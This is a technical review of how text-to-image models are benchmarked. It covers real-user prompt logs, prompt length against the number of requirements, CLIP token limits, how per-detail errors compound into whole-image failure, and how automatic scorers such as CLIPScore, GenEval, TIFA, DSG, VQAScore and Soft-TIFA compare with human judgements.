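- One user demands photorealism above all and says to sacrifice background and complexity for it. Scoring gives every question equal weight, so a model that follows this instruction and drops some background objects loses points.
- Another user wants Arabic calligraphy that exactly replicates "the reference image". The benchmark contains no such image, so no model can do what the user asked.
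- A third asks for a Romantic picture of "Like arrows in the hands of a warrior". In Psalm 127, where the line comes from, the arrows stand for a parent's children. The first questions on the checklist are about a warrior, arrows and visible hands.

These examples show a trade-off between control and realism. A researcher knows what "5 burgers and one bonsai" tests and can write twenty more prompts like it. The ring drawing and the banner are things people actually wanted, but each request combines dozens of requirements, and some of what the person meant depends on context that the benchmark doesn't have. A good score on controlled prompts shows that a model has a skill, but realistic requests are needed to test whether its skills are enough for a real job.

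### Hard prompts and arena users are both unusual

Ban and colleagues chose their 310 prompts to be hard, so the set is not typical even of the arena's prompts. The hard prompts have a median length of 1,714 characters and a median of 31 questions. Ban and colleagues also drew 10,000 training prompts at random from the same pool, and these have medians of 396 characters and 17 questions. More than three quarters of the hard prompts are longer than three quarters of the training prompts.

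Choosing hard prompts is a sensible way to separate strong models, but it can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A meets 90% of the requirements in everyday prompts and 60% in hard ones, while model B meets 85% and 70%. B scores higher on a benchmark of hard prompts, but A is the better choice for a user if fewer than a third of that user's prompts are hard.

For a more typical sample, Ban and colleagues drew another 1,000 prompts at random to test the models they had trained. They say that results on these prompts give an unbiased estimate for the real-world distribution. That is true for filtered English prompts on one site, but people who visit an arena probably have an unusual interest in comparing models, and a few of them may write a large share of the prompts. Among the first 22 prompts in the published file are three pairs that share much of their wording, most likely because the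 same person wrote both prompts in each pair.

Heavy users can also dominate prompt logs from other services. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, collected 16 days of prompts from Midjourney's public channels in late 2023. Three quarters of the users entered fewer than 15 prompts, while one entered 3,666. A random sample of prompts therefore overrepresents heavy users. Sampling users first, and then one prompt from each, would fix that.

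The choice of site matters too. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) compared DiffusionDB with Civiverse, a collection of prompts from Civitai, and found more about artists, painting techniques and portraits in DiffusionDB. It attributes the differences in theme to the two platforms' users and content rules. Social media introduces another bias. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* took 848 text-to-image prompts from Twitter/X posts, and notes that people who post for an audience have a reason to show off something new. It adds that every log is limited because users mostly ask for what they think the current model can do.

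### What people ask for

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of prompt logs. It covered more than two million prompts, mainly from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney users in 2022. Among the 50 most frequent terms, 25 concerned form, such as "painting", "cinematic" or "detailed", and only nine concerned the subject. Benchmarks emphasize the subject instead. Style is one of eleven challenge types in PartiPrompts and one of twelve skills in Gecko2K, and most of the rest concern objects and their number, properties or arrangement.

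People used some of those style terms to get better pictures out of weak models. "Trending on artstation", a reference to a portfolio site for artists, was among the ten most common phrases in 2022. By late 2023 it had dropped out of Midjourney's top ten, and McCormack and colleagues think this was probably because newer models produced good pictures without it. So the 2022 logs overstate how much people cared about style, though probably not by enough to account for the difference from the benchmarks. The topics were mostly recreational, with many prompts for colouring books, fantasy art and Christmas cards.

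Xie and colleagues also found that many users were exploring. The median session had four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, and people often swapped one word for another, such as "cat" for "dog" or "red" for "blue". Someone who does this has no fixed picture in mind yet, so how faithfully an image matches any one of their prompts is weak evidence of whether the session gave them what they wanted.

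The more recent study *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini, from the same three months as the arena prompts. To protect privacy, software sorted the conversations into clusters and summarised each cluster, so nobody read individual prompts.

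| Use | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Social media trends | 375 |
| Brand and marketing material | 191 |
| Product pictures and online shops | 135 |
| Architecture and interiors | 66 |
| Teaching and technical information | 64 |

These numbers show variety within each use, not each use's share of all requests. The researchers left out conversations they couldn't classify and kept only the recreational clusters that matched known social media trends, so someone's private birthday card would not appear.

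The study describes kinds of use that prompt benchmarks leave out. Its list of features to look for includes removing people from a picture, changing a background and repairing an old photograph, all of which start from an image the user already has. Conversations averaged about 2.5 prompts, while a benchmark prompt has no follow-up. Because of the privacy protection, nobody can turn these conversations into a public benchmark, so benchmark makers have to rely on sites where people post their prompts openly.

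### Prompts in other languages

In each of the three logs that McCormack and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the prompts were in English. Gemini's users are more varied, and Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese are among their common languages. A translated English benchmark would test whether a model understands other languages, but its requests would still be those of English speakers.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, avoided this by sampling 2,000 Chinese and 2,000 English prompts separately. They used real traffic to set the topics for the general half, which contains no text-rendering tasks, then adjusted the proportions so that every topic had enough prompts. Portraits make up 19.7% of the general Chinese prompts, while no topic exceeds 11% of the English ones. About 60% of the general prompts in each language don't name a style, though the people behind such requests,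 like the host of the card night, may well have had one in mind.

### Do short prompts stand for novices?

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, use prompt length to represent two kinds of user. Half of their 1,000 prompts are short and half are long, with the boundary at 235 characters in English and 70 in Chinese. They say that novices prefer brief descriptions and professionals need detailed specifications, but they cite no user data to support this.

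The available figures on length provide little support for the idea. The arena lengths in the table below were converted from characters at about 5.9 per word, the ratio implied by Ban and colleagues' figures. The 2022 counts include punctuation marks, so they are slightly too high.

| Prompts | Mean words | Median words |
|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts and similar early sets | 8 to 15 | – |
| WeGenBench, general English prompts | 31 | 27 |
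| Midjourney users, 2022 | 27 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion users, 2022 | 30 | 26 |
| Arena users, early 2026 | 105 | 68 |
| Arena-T2I Hard | 430 | 290 |

Only a quarter of ordinary arena prompts have 211 characters or fewer, so well over half would count as long in Qwen-Image-Bench. Unless most visitors to the arena are professionals, many amateurs write long prompts, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

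Between mid-2022 and late 2023, the number of Midjourney users in the logs grew twentyfold and the average prompt became a third shorter. Newcomers may have written shorter prompts, but users were also dropping phrases like "trending on artstation" in those months, which would have shortened prompts regardless of who wrote them. Prompt length also varies by language. Liang and colleagues describe English prompts as concise and Chinese ones as longer and more descriptive.

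Li and colleagues' method for making long prompts is also a problem. Two language models drafted prompts to cover chosen items from a list of 56 things to test, and professional artists then rejected or rewrote the drafts, which gives the set some grounding in professional practice. For the long versions, a language model expanded existing prompts, adding detail while preserving the meaning. Professionals write long prompts because they have made many decisions about the picture, but the extra detail in these prompts came from a language model, so they are closer to a novice's short request after prompt rewriting.

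## Long prompts and prompts with many requirements

Lengthening a prompt usually adds requirements as well as words, so when a model does badly on long prompts, either could be the cause. A user can say the same thing more briefly if the number of words is the problem, but has to ask for less if the number of requirements is.

### Benchmarks of 67, 82 and 250 words

*ELLA* introduced DPG-Bench, the Dense Prompt Graph Benchmark, which has 1,065 prompts averaging 67 words, compared with 9 for PartiPrompts. GPT-4 wrote the prompts by adding a scene, attributes and relations to short texts from MS-COCO, PartiPrompts and another prompt set, and to random groups of one to four objects. People checked the results, and GPT-4 then wrote questions about each prompt. Each model tested generates four images per prompt, and a vision-language model answers the questions about the images. The score is the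 average share of requirements met.

The first results ranged from 63.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 83.5 for DALL-E 3. Two years later, *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 86.9 for Z-Image and 87.3 for Qwen-Image-2512, both open models. Good models now score within a few points of each other. Because the score includes partial credit for each prompt, an 87 doesn't show how many pictures matched their prompts completely.

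In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used much longer prompts for their LPG-Bench. A language model generated 500 themes, the researchers kept 200, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each into a description of at least 250 words, which people then polished. One prompt describes "a mystical figure known as the Wind Whisperer" on a cliff. Thirteen models each made one image per prompt, and 15 annotators compared images in pairs, choosing the one that followed the prompt better or calling a tie. Qwen-Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1 ranked highest. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was second to last.

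These are rankings, so they don't show how much of a 250-word prompt even the best model got right. Wang and colleagues also didn't test short versions of the same prompts, and the models might have ranked in much the same order with 20-word versions. The same goes for the 430-word prompts of Arena-T2I Hard.

*LongT2IBench* (Yang, Gu and colleagues) uses shorter prompts, averaging 82 words and spread evenly over five length bands, from 30–50 words to more than 110. The 3,000 prompts come from real users, GPT-4 and detailed photo captions. GPT-4 and human annotators broke each prompt into objects, attributes and relations. Annotators then marked which of these were right in 14,000 images from six models, and the score is the share they marked as right. The score fell gradually as prompts got longer, and relations were wrong especially often.

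Adding details to a prompt doesn't automatically lower the share that come out right, so each detail must have been less likely to come out right in a longer prompt. But the longer prompts also described more things, so either the length or the number of things described could explain the trend.

### Where older text encoders stop reading

Some models can process only a limited amount of prompt text. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use CLIP-type encoders, which accept at most 77 tokens, including one that marks the start of the text and one that marks the end. In the standard setup, the software drops everything past that limit.

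DPG-Bench prompts average 84 CLIP tokens, or about 1.25 per word. At that rate, the encoder reaches its limit after roughly 60 words, so it receives only about the first quarter of a 250-word prompt. If someone describes the room for the card-night picture in the first 60 words and only then mentions seven dogs, the model gets no information about the dogs.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev work around CLIP's limit on prompt length by combining it with T5, a language model that accepts longer text, so words that CLIP loses can still reach the image generator. Yang and colleagues also describe LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes longer inputs, and LongAlign, which encodes each sentence of a prompt separately.

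*ELLA* replaced the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with T5 and trained a small connector between T5 and the image generators, which it left unchanged. On DPG-Bench, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score rose from 63.2 to 74.9 and SDXL's from 74.7 to 80.2.

The extra room can't explain all of that gain. The new version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also raised its score for giving objects the right colours from 0.38 to 0.69 on T2I-CompBench, where prompts average under 10 words and fit easily within CLIP's limit. Either CLIP handles such descriptions poorly even when it receives them in full, or the connector's training on 34 million images with mostly detailed captions helped.

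The limit also affects scoring. On LPG-Bench, the CLIP score matched the annotators' choice on 48.5% of the pairs that had a winner, which is about chance.

### The same request in few words and in many

In *TIIF-Bench*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only prompt length. Their 5,000 prompts come in pairs, each with a short version and a long one that GPT-4o wrote with instructions to preserve the meaning. GPT-4o also judges most of the images by answering yes/no questions about the core content. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results on about a tenth of the prompts, along with Liu and colleagues' results for Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512.

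| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| Z-Image | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| SDXL | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| Playground v2 | 45.6 | 52.8 |
| PixArt-α | 44.4 | 50.5 |

The three best models lose less than two points on long prompts. GPT-4o may score higher because it is also the judge, but that should affect its scores on both versions of the prompts about equally.

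SDXL loses 13 points, as one would expect when the encoder cuts off the text. But Playground v2 gains 7 points with the same architecture, including the CLIP encoders. Wei and colleagues credit the way the Playground models feed text into the generator, but Playground v2 shares that design with SDXL, so a difference in training seems more likely.

Extra words can also help when a model doesn't handle a term well. Wei and colleagues found that PixArt-α and the Playground models respond poorly to style names such as "Ghibli", and do better when a longer prompt describes the look. PixArt-α's style score rose from 50 to 77, although on only about 30 prompts. For some models, longer prompts made lettering worse. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's lettering score fell from 70.5 to 42.5, probably because the model often failed to separate the words it was supposed to paint from the surrounding description.

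The pairs don't isolate length as cleanly as Wei and colleagues intended, because the long prompts often add content. One short prompt is "A cup is positioned to the left of a pig." In the long version, the cup is ceramic or maybe porcelain, the pig is a silent observer, and the scene is wrapped in stillness. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) compared the two versions of such prompts and found that over 90% of the pairs it analysed had gained content. That figure counts texture and atmosphere as requirements, and it would be lower if details like "stillness" were treated as decoration. Still, depicting the porcelain and the stillness requires more of a model than depicting only a cup and a pig.

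### Counting rules instead of words

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque built their own benchmark to separate the two factors. *Imag-Eval* has 1,140 prompts containing 8,842 rules about number, colour, size, position, emotion and lettering. They chose the rules first and then had GPT-5 turn them into a description. They measure a prompt's difficulty by its "compositional load":

$$CL = I + E + T + C_w + Si_w + Sp_w$$

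Here I is the number of individual objects, E the number of emotions and T the number of texts to paint. The last three terms count colour, size and position rules, once for every object they apply to. "One blue apple" therefore has a load of 2 (one apple and one colour), while "five blue apples" has a load of 10. The prompts are almost equally long, but the model has many more chances to make a mistake on the second.

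The most convincing test uses only prompts of 50 to 77 tokens, with about 100 at each of three difficulty levels. Average prompt length was between 63 and 67 tokens at every level, but the models did worse on most skills as difficulty increased.

The researchers also ran a regression on length and load together. Accuracy in counting, position, size and colour fell as load rose, while length had no detectable effect on any of them. The link with load was strongest for counting, with a standardised coefficient of −0.36, compared with 0.02 for length. For emotion, accuracy fell with length but not with load. Lettering errors rose with both, which fits the trouble Stable Diffusion 3.5 had in TIIF-Bench.

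The regression is weaker evidence than the matched prompts because length and load rise together in this benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate. The published diagnostics suggest a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.85. The prompts are also moderate in length, averaging 109 tokens at the hardest level. *Imag-Eval* is good evidence that requirements matter more than length in prompts of 50 or 100 words, but it doesn't test whether that holds at 250 or 430 words.

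### Ten requirements in twelve words

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, took the opposite approach from the long-prompt benchmarks and packed many requirements into few words. Software builds the 800 prompts from templates by filling slots for number, attribute, object and relation. The vocabulary is small:

- 40 objects, half of them animals
- 18 colours, patterns and materials
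- 6 positions, such as "behind", and 3 actions, such as "chasing"
- numbers from two to seven

Each filled slot is an atom, but "a" and "and" don't count. "Two metal toys" has three atoms. The hardest prompts have ten, as in "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Each level from three atoms to ten has 100 prompts, so a researcher can see how accuracy changes as the number of requirements grows.

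Kamath and colleagues had people mark each atom as right or wrong in images that eight models made from half of the prompts. A whole prompt counts as right only if all of its atoms are. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did best, getting 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts. On ten-atom prompts, which are only about a dozen words long, it got everything right 4% of the time.

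The errors are concentrated in a few skills. Gemini drew the right objects 99% of the time, the right attributes 91% of the time, and the right actions 87% of the time, but got only about 70% of counts and 70% of positions right. Qwen-Image had similar results for objects and counts, but got only 60% of positions and 71% of actions right.

Newer models share some of these weaknesses. When annotators checked images for the *Imag-Eval* prompts that combine every skill, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 0.96 on colour but 0.73 on position and 0.70 on counting. About a third of its images also contained something incoherent, such as a missing body part or a floating object. Z-Image-Turbo scored 0.98 on colour and 0.55 on counting.

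GenEval 2 also tests the effect of prompt length. Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each prompt to several times its length, up to 110 words, but still judged the images against the original checklist. The share of fully correct prompts rose from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev, and from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini. The expansions describe each object plainly, in separate sentences, which is probably easier to follow than TIIF-Bench's literary prose about the pig.

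### How small errors add up

If a model gets each atom right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n atoms right with probability

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^{\,n}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, p is 0.844. Averaging over the eight levels gives

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} 0.844^{\,n} \approx 0.36$$

which is not far from the observed 31%. So the large gap between the two scores is mostly what one should expect when a model gets about one detail in six wrong. The individual levels show where the calculation breaks down:

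| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all right | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |
| Observed, all right | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |

The formula works well up to six atoms. Beyond that, Gemini does clearly worse than predicted. Each level has only 50 rated images, but across the top four levels Gemini got 27 of 200 prompts right, while the formula predicts 48. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

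Every detail seems to get harder to draw correctly as the scene fills up. If errors were independent, a 4% success rate on ten atoms would require a rate of about 72% per atom, well below the average of 84%. Crowded prompts may also contain more of the hard kinds of atom, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the low success rate. Based on Gemini's separate rates for objects, attributes, counts, positions and actions, the flamingo prompt should still succeed about 22% of the time.

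With 30 requirements, about the number in a typical Arena-T2I Hard prompt, a rate of 84.4% gives

$$0.844^{30} \approx 0.006$$

That is one fully correct picture in about 160, although the average picture would still have 25 of its 30 details right. A model would need to meet each requirement 97.7% of the time to have an even chance of getting all 30 right. These figures are only a rough guide to real requests, because GenEval 2 includes many counts and odd combinations, while a designer's brief may have plenty of easy requirements, such as a white background. If a model met each of the 30 requirements 99% of the time, as Gemini does for drawing the right object, the chance of a perfect picture would be 74%.

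Errors also tend to cluster, which makes perfect pictures more common than the formula implies. If a model leaves out the sheep, the sheep can't be green or stand behind the croissants, so one mistake fails three requirements. If the 30 requirements formed ten groups of three that always passed or failed together, the chance of a perfect picture would be 0.844 to the power of ten, or 18%. If every picture were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance would be 84.4% however many requirements there were.

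Errors can cluster by prompt as well. Suppose a model gets 95% of details right on half of its prompts and 73.8% on the other half. The average is still 84.4%, but the model would get all 30 details right on about 11% of prompts, nearly all of them from the easier half. FLUX.1-dev shows this pattern in GenEval 2. It got 67% of atoms right, so the formula predicts that it would get 11% of whole prompts right. It got 15%, because it succeeded on 48% of three-atom prompts and on none with eight or more.

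A system can also improve its results by checking its pictures and trying again. In *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model split each prompt into yes/no criteria, and a vision-language model checked the picture against them. If the picture failed any, the system revised the prompt and made another, up to five in total. If none met every criterion, it returned the one that met the most. On GenEval 2, this raised Qwen-Image-2512's score from 29.0 to 70.4 and Z-Image-Turbo's from 31.0 to 63.5, which put the small Z-Image-Turbo ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. On DPG-Bench, it added less than one point to either model's score. Correcting the only wrong count in a picture turns a failed prompt into a successful one, but it hardly changes an average over all the details.

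These GenEval 2 scores come from an automatic method, Soft-TIFA, and are higher than human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 with Soft-TIFA and 31.0 with human raters, so a score of 70.4 doesn't mean that seven in ten pictures were flawless.

### Most details right, or all of them

For finished work, "everything right" is closer to what a user needs. A LinkedIn banner with one misspelled word in the headline is unusable until someone fixes it, and so is a technical drawing of a ring with one wrong measurement. One error also makes assembly instructions unusable, or a product picture that has to match the product. The 84% figure makes a model look far more dependable for such jobs than it is.

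"Most details right" is the better measure when someone is exploring ideas, because a person about to change "cat" to "dog" in the next prompt loses little if the cushion is the wrong shade of blue.

Strict scoring has its own weakness, because the judge's errors add up too. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct details would fail 26% of flawless pictures with 30 requirements.

Both measures also treat all requirements as equally important. The 48-prompt benchmark by Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) weights them instead. One of its prompts is for a car-shaped mailbox beside a snowy road. FLUX.2's picture met seven of the eight requirements, including the four tires, the snow and the exact address on the sign, but the mailbox didn't look like a car. A plain average would give it 88%. It scored 50 because the missing car shape had a heavy weight and three other faults brought penalties.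 A strict score would be zero, which would probably seem right to anyone who wanted a car-shaped mailbox.

Most users need all the essential details to be right, along with most of the others. If five of 30 requirements are essential, a model that meets each requirement 84.4% of the time has a 43% chance of getting all five right, assuming independent errors. That is a much better guide to whether the picture will be usable than either the 84% rate or the 0.6% chance of meeting all 30 requirements. Calculating it requires knowing which five are essential, and most prompts don't include that information.

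## Scoring an image against its prompt automatically

Having people check every image is slow and expensive. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) spent $3,600 on annotations for 1,200 images in *GenEval*, or $3 per image. Most benchmarks therefore use software to do the checking. The main methods differ in how far they break down the prompt before comparing it with the image. A prompt from GenEval 2 that shows these differences well is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven atoms.

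### CLIPScore: one number for the whole picture

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to rate captions that software had written for photographs. Researchers later used the same score in the other direction, to rate pictures made from a text. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, and takes three steps:

1. One network turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers, v.
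2. The other turns the text, with "A photo depicts" in front of it, into a second list of 512 numbers, c.
3. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with negative values set to zero, times 2.5:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosine similarities Hessel and colleagues saw ran from about 0 to 0.4. The method scores roughly 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

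CLIP is trained to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, and for most web images it can do this by recognising the main objects. A picture of plastic bicycles and white cows contains all the objects and attributes in the example prompt, so it may score about as well as a correct picture. *TIFA* suggests that this happens because CLIP compresses the whole text and the whole image into one summary each, which loses information about which object has which attribute.

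CLIPScore is also poor at detecting counting errors. It gave SDXL and IF-XL, another open model from 2023, almost the same score, at 36.7 and 36.5 on a 100-point scale. As measured by GenEval, IF-XL drew the right number of objects 66% of the time and SDXL 39%. What counts as a high CLIPScore also depends on the style of the image. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, note that 0.3 is on the low side for a realistic image and on the high side for pixel art.

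### GenEval: an object detector and fixed rules

GenEval avoids the problem of understanding language by using only prompts that software has built from templates, such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". Each of its 553 prompts comes with a record of the required objects, numbers, colours and positions. The scoring then works like this:

1. An object detector trained on MS-COCO photographs finds and outlines the objects. It reports how confident it is in each one, and detections below 0.3 don't count. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to report surplus objects when a picture contains several of the same type.
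2. For counting prompts, the number of detected objects must equal the number in the prompt.
3. For position, the software compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects.
4. For colour, it crops the picture to one object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among ten colour names.
5. The picture passes only if everything is right. Each model makes four pictures per prompt, and the final score is the average of the six task averages.

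The position rule requires a visible gap. If object A has its centre at (x_A, y_A), width w_A and height h_A, and y increases downwards, then

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A+w_B)\ \Rightarrow\ B \text{ is right of } A$$

$$y_B < y_A - 0.1\,(h_A+h_B)\ \Rightarrow\ B \text{ is above } A$$

with matching rules for left and below. (The paper prints the "above" condition with the wrong inequality sign, evidently a misprint.)

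In 2023, GenEval's verdicts matched a human annotator's 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore's matched 80% of the time, but only after Ghosh and colleagues had picked the best pass mark for each task separately. The gap between the two methods was much wider on counting, at 22 points.

The rules and their failures are easy to inspect. The detector recognises 80 types of object but not materials, so it could find the cows in the example but not check that they are plastic. There is no rule for "in front of", which needs depth. Kamath and colleagues point out that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail, because the two boxes overlap too much. The colour check can go wrong on objects with holes, since the detector may treat what shows through the holes as part of the object. Clip art and overlapping objects of the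 same type also cause mistakes. Outside the counting task, extra objects are not penalised, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for "a book and a laptop".

### TIFA: questions written by a language model

TIFA works with almost any prompt, because it replaces fixed rules with questions in ordinary language. For "A photo of three dogs", the steps are:

1. GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt: photo, three, dogs.
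2. It writes two questions for each element. For "three", one is "are there three dogs?", where the right answer is yes. The other is "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of one to four.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, without any picture. If its answers don't match GPT-3's, the software drops the question.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the picture.

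The score is the share of the N questions where the judge's answer â matches the expected answer a:

$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_i=a_i\big]$$

The filter in step 3 works well. People who checked 1,000 of the surviving questions found only seven unreasonable ones. TIFA's scores followed human ratings of 800 pictures much better than CLIPScore's did, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.33 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The best judge model gave the same answer as people on 84.5% of the questions. At least three quarters of the answers it marked wrong were due to errors in the picture, and the rest were due to errors by the judge.

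Experts who reviewed 30 prompts for Cho and colleagues found that 78.5% of TIFA's questions asked about a single fact, and that only 65.4% were free of duplicates. When a question combines facts, as in "is there a blue motorcycle?", a "no" is ambiguous because the colour could be wrong or the motorcycle could be missing. Duplicate questions give some details extra weight for no reason.

*What makes a good metric?* (2024) found that on MS-COCO captions, scores from question-based metrics fell as the number of questions rose, with rank correlations stronger than −0.9. Some of this drop is legitimate, since prompts with more content are harder to follow, but it means one could predict much of the score without looking at the image. The expected answer is also usually "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" would get a high score too.

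### Missing objects and their attributes

A judge model may deny that a picture contains a motorcycle and then confirm that the motorcycle is blue. Cho and colleagues designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph, or DSG, to prevent this. They named it after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired the idea of splitting a prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false. A language model makes three passes over the prompt:

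1. It lists the atoms: objects, attributes, relations, and global features such as the lighting.
2. It turns each atom into one yes/no question.
3. It records which questions depend on which others. "Are the cows plastic?" depends on "Are there any cows?", and "Are the bicycles in front of the cows?" depends on both the cows and the bicycles.

If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it fails as well. Ban and colleagues use the same rule for Arena-T2I Hard, where chains of dependent questions can be five deep. Written out, the result y for question q is

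$$y_q=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any question that } q \text{ depends on has failed}\\ 1 & \text{if none has failed and the judge answers yes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the score is the average of y over all questions.

With the strongest of Cho and colleagues' three judge models, the rule raised the share of answers that matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. Some of that gain comes from the study's design, which let annotators mark a question as invalid when its object was missing. The total score's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.57 with or without the rule. So the rule mainly helps to identify what went wrong in a picture.

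It also makes some of the judge's mistakes affect the score more. One of Ban and colleagues' test prompts describes the Hindu god Vishnu under a peepal tree, a kind of fig. They put the 33 questions to Gemini 3 Flash in two ways. When given one question at a time, the model accepted the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it. When given all the questions at once, it answered that there was no peepal tree, so the leaves and the sunlight failed automatically. Three of the 33 points, or 9% of the score, depended on identifying a fig tree. Such cases seem to average out, though. The two methods gave the same answer 93.8% of the time, and asking everything at once was slightly more accurate.

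### From yes or no to a probability

A vision-language model writes its answer by choosing among possible next words, each with a probability. A plain "yes" discards the difference between 51% and 99%. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), keeps it. The method needs no checklist, only one question that contains the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

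$$\text{VQAScore}=P\big(\text{“Yes”}\mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘}prompt\text{’? Please answer yes or no.”}\big)$$

This is simple, and no requirement can be lost in turning the prompt into a checklist. But a score of 0.4 for the bicycles and cows doesn't show whether the count, the colour or the arrangement is wrong, and the judge has to assess all seven atoms in a single step.

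Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues made for GenEval 2, combines the two ideas. Templates produce one question for each atom, so the checklist is complete by construction. The judge, an open model called Qwen3-VL, supplies the probability p of the right answer to each question. There are two ways to average them:

$$\text{arithmetic mean}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

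The arithmetic mean estimates the share of the prompt's details that are correct in the image. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one very low probability lowers that mean sharply.

### Four white bicycles, three plastic cows

Suppose a model draws the bicycles well but seems to have added a fourth cow, half hidden behind the others. A judge might give these invented probabilities:

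| Question | Right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.95 |
| What colour are the bicycles? | white | 0.90 |
| Are there any bicycles? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.80 |
| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.30 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.90 |
| Are there any cows? | yes | 0.98 |

Counting every probability above 0.5 as a pass, the same seven answers give four different scores:

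| Way of combining the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of passes, as in TIFA | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 0.78 |
| All or nothing | 0 |

Although the geometric mean is meant to estimate whole-prompt success, the root in its formula puts it much closer to the share of passes than to the all-or-nothing score. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.18, which would be the chance that everything is right if the answers were independent. Taking the seventh root turns that back into a typical value for a single atom.

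Real judge models are often far more certain than this. Kamath and colleagues show an image that FLUX.1-dev made from the same prompt, with both counts wrong. Qwen3-VL gave each of the two correct counts a probability below one in ten million and everything else 0.99. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean 0.01, so in this case only the geometric mean gave the incorrect image a low score.

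Now suppose the picture has four white bicycles and no cows. The three questions that concern only the bicycles still pass. "Are there any cows?" gets 0.02 and the count of three cows gets 0.05, but an inaccurate judge might still give 0.60 to the cows being plastic and 0.70 to the bicycles being in front of them. A flat checklist then counts five passes out of seven, or 0.71, for a picture that lacks half of what the prompt describes. Under the dependency rule, the questions about count, plastic and position all fail because the cows are missing, which leaves three passes, or 0.43. Soft-TIFA has no such rule, and its arithmetic mean is still 0.60, but its geometric mean falls to 0.32 because of the two very low values.

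### How closely the scores match people's judgements

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods on pictures that people had already checked atom by atom. They measured each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen picture that people called fully right a higher score than a randomly chosen one that they called wrong. Random scoring would get 50 and a perfect method 100.

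| Judge model | Prompts given to the image models | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Original and rewritten | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | Original only | 91.2 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | Original and rewritten | 86.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

Soft-TIFA ranks first when Qwen3-VL is the judge, but it leads VQAScore by less than a point on the original prompts, and VQAScore is slightly ahead when GPT-4o is the judge. The choice of judge model matters about as much as the choice of method.

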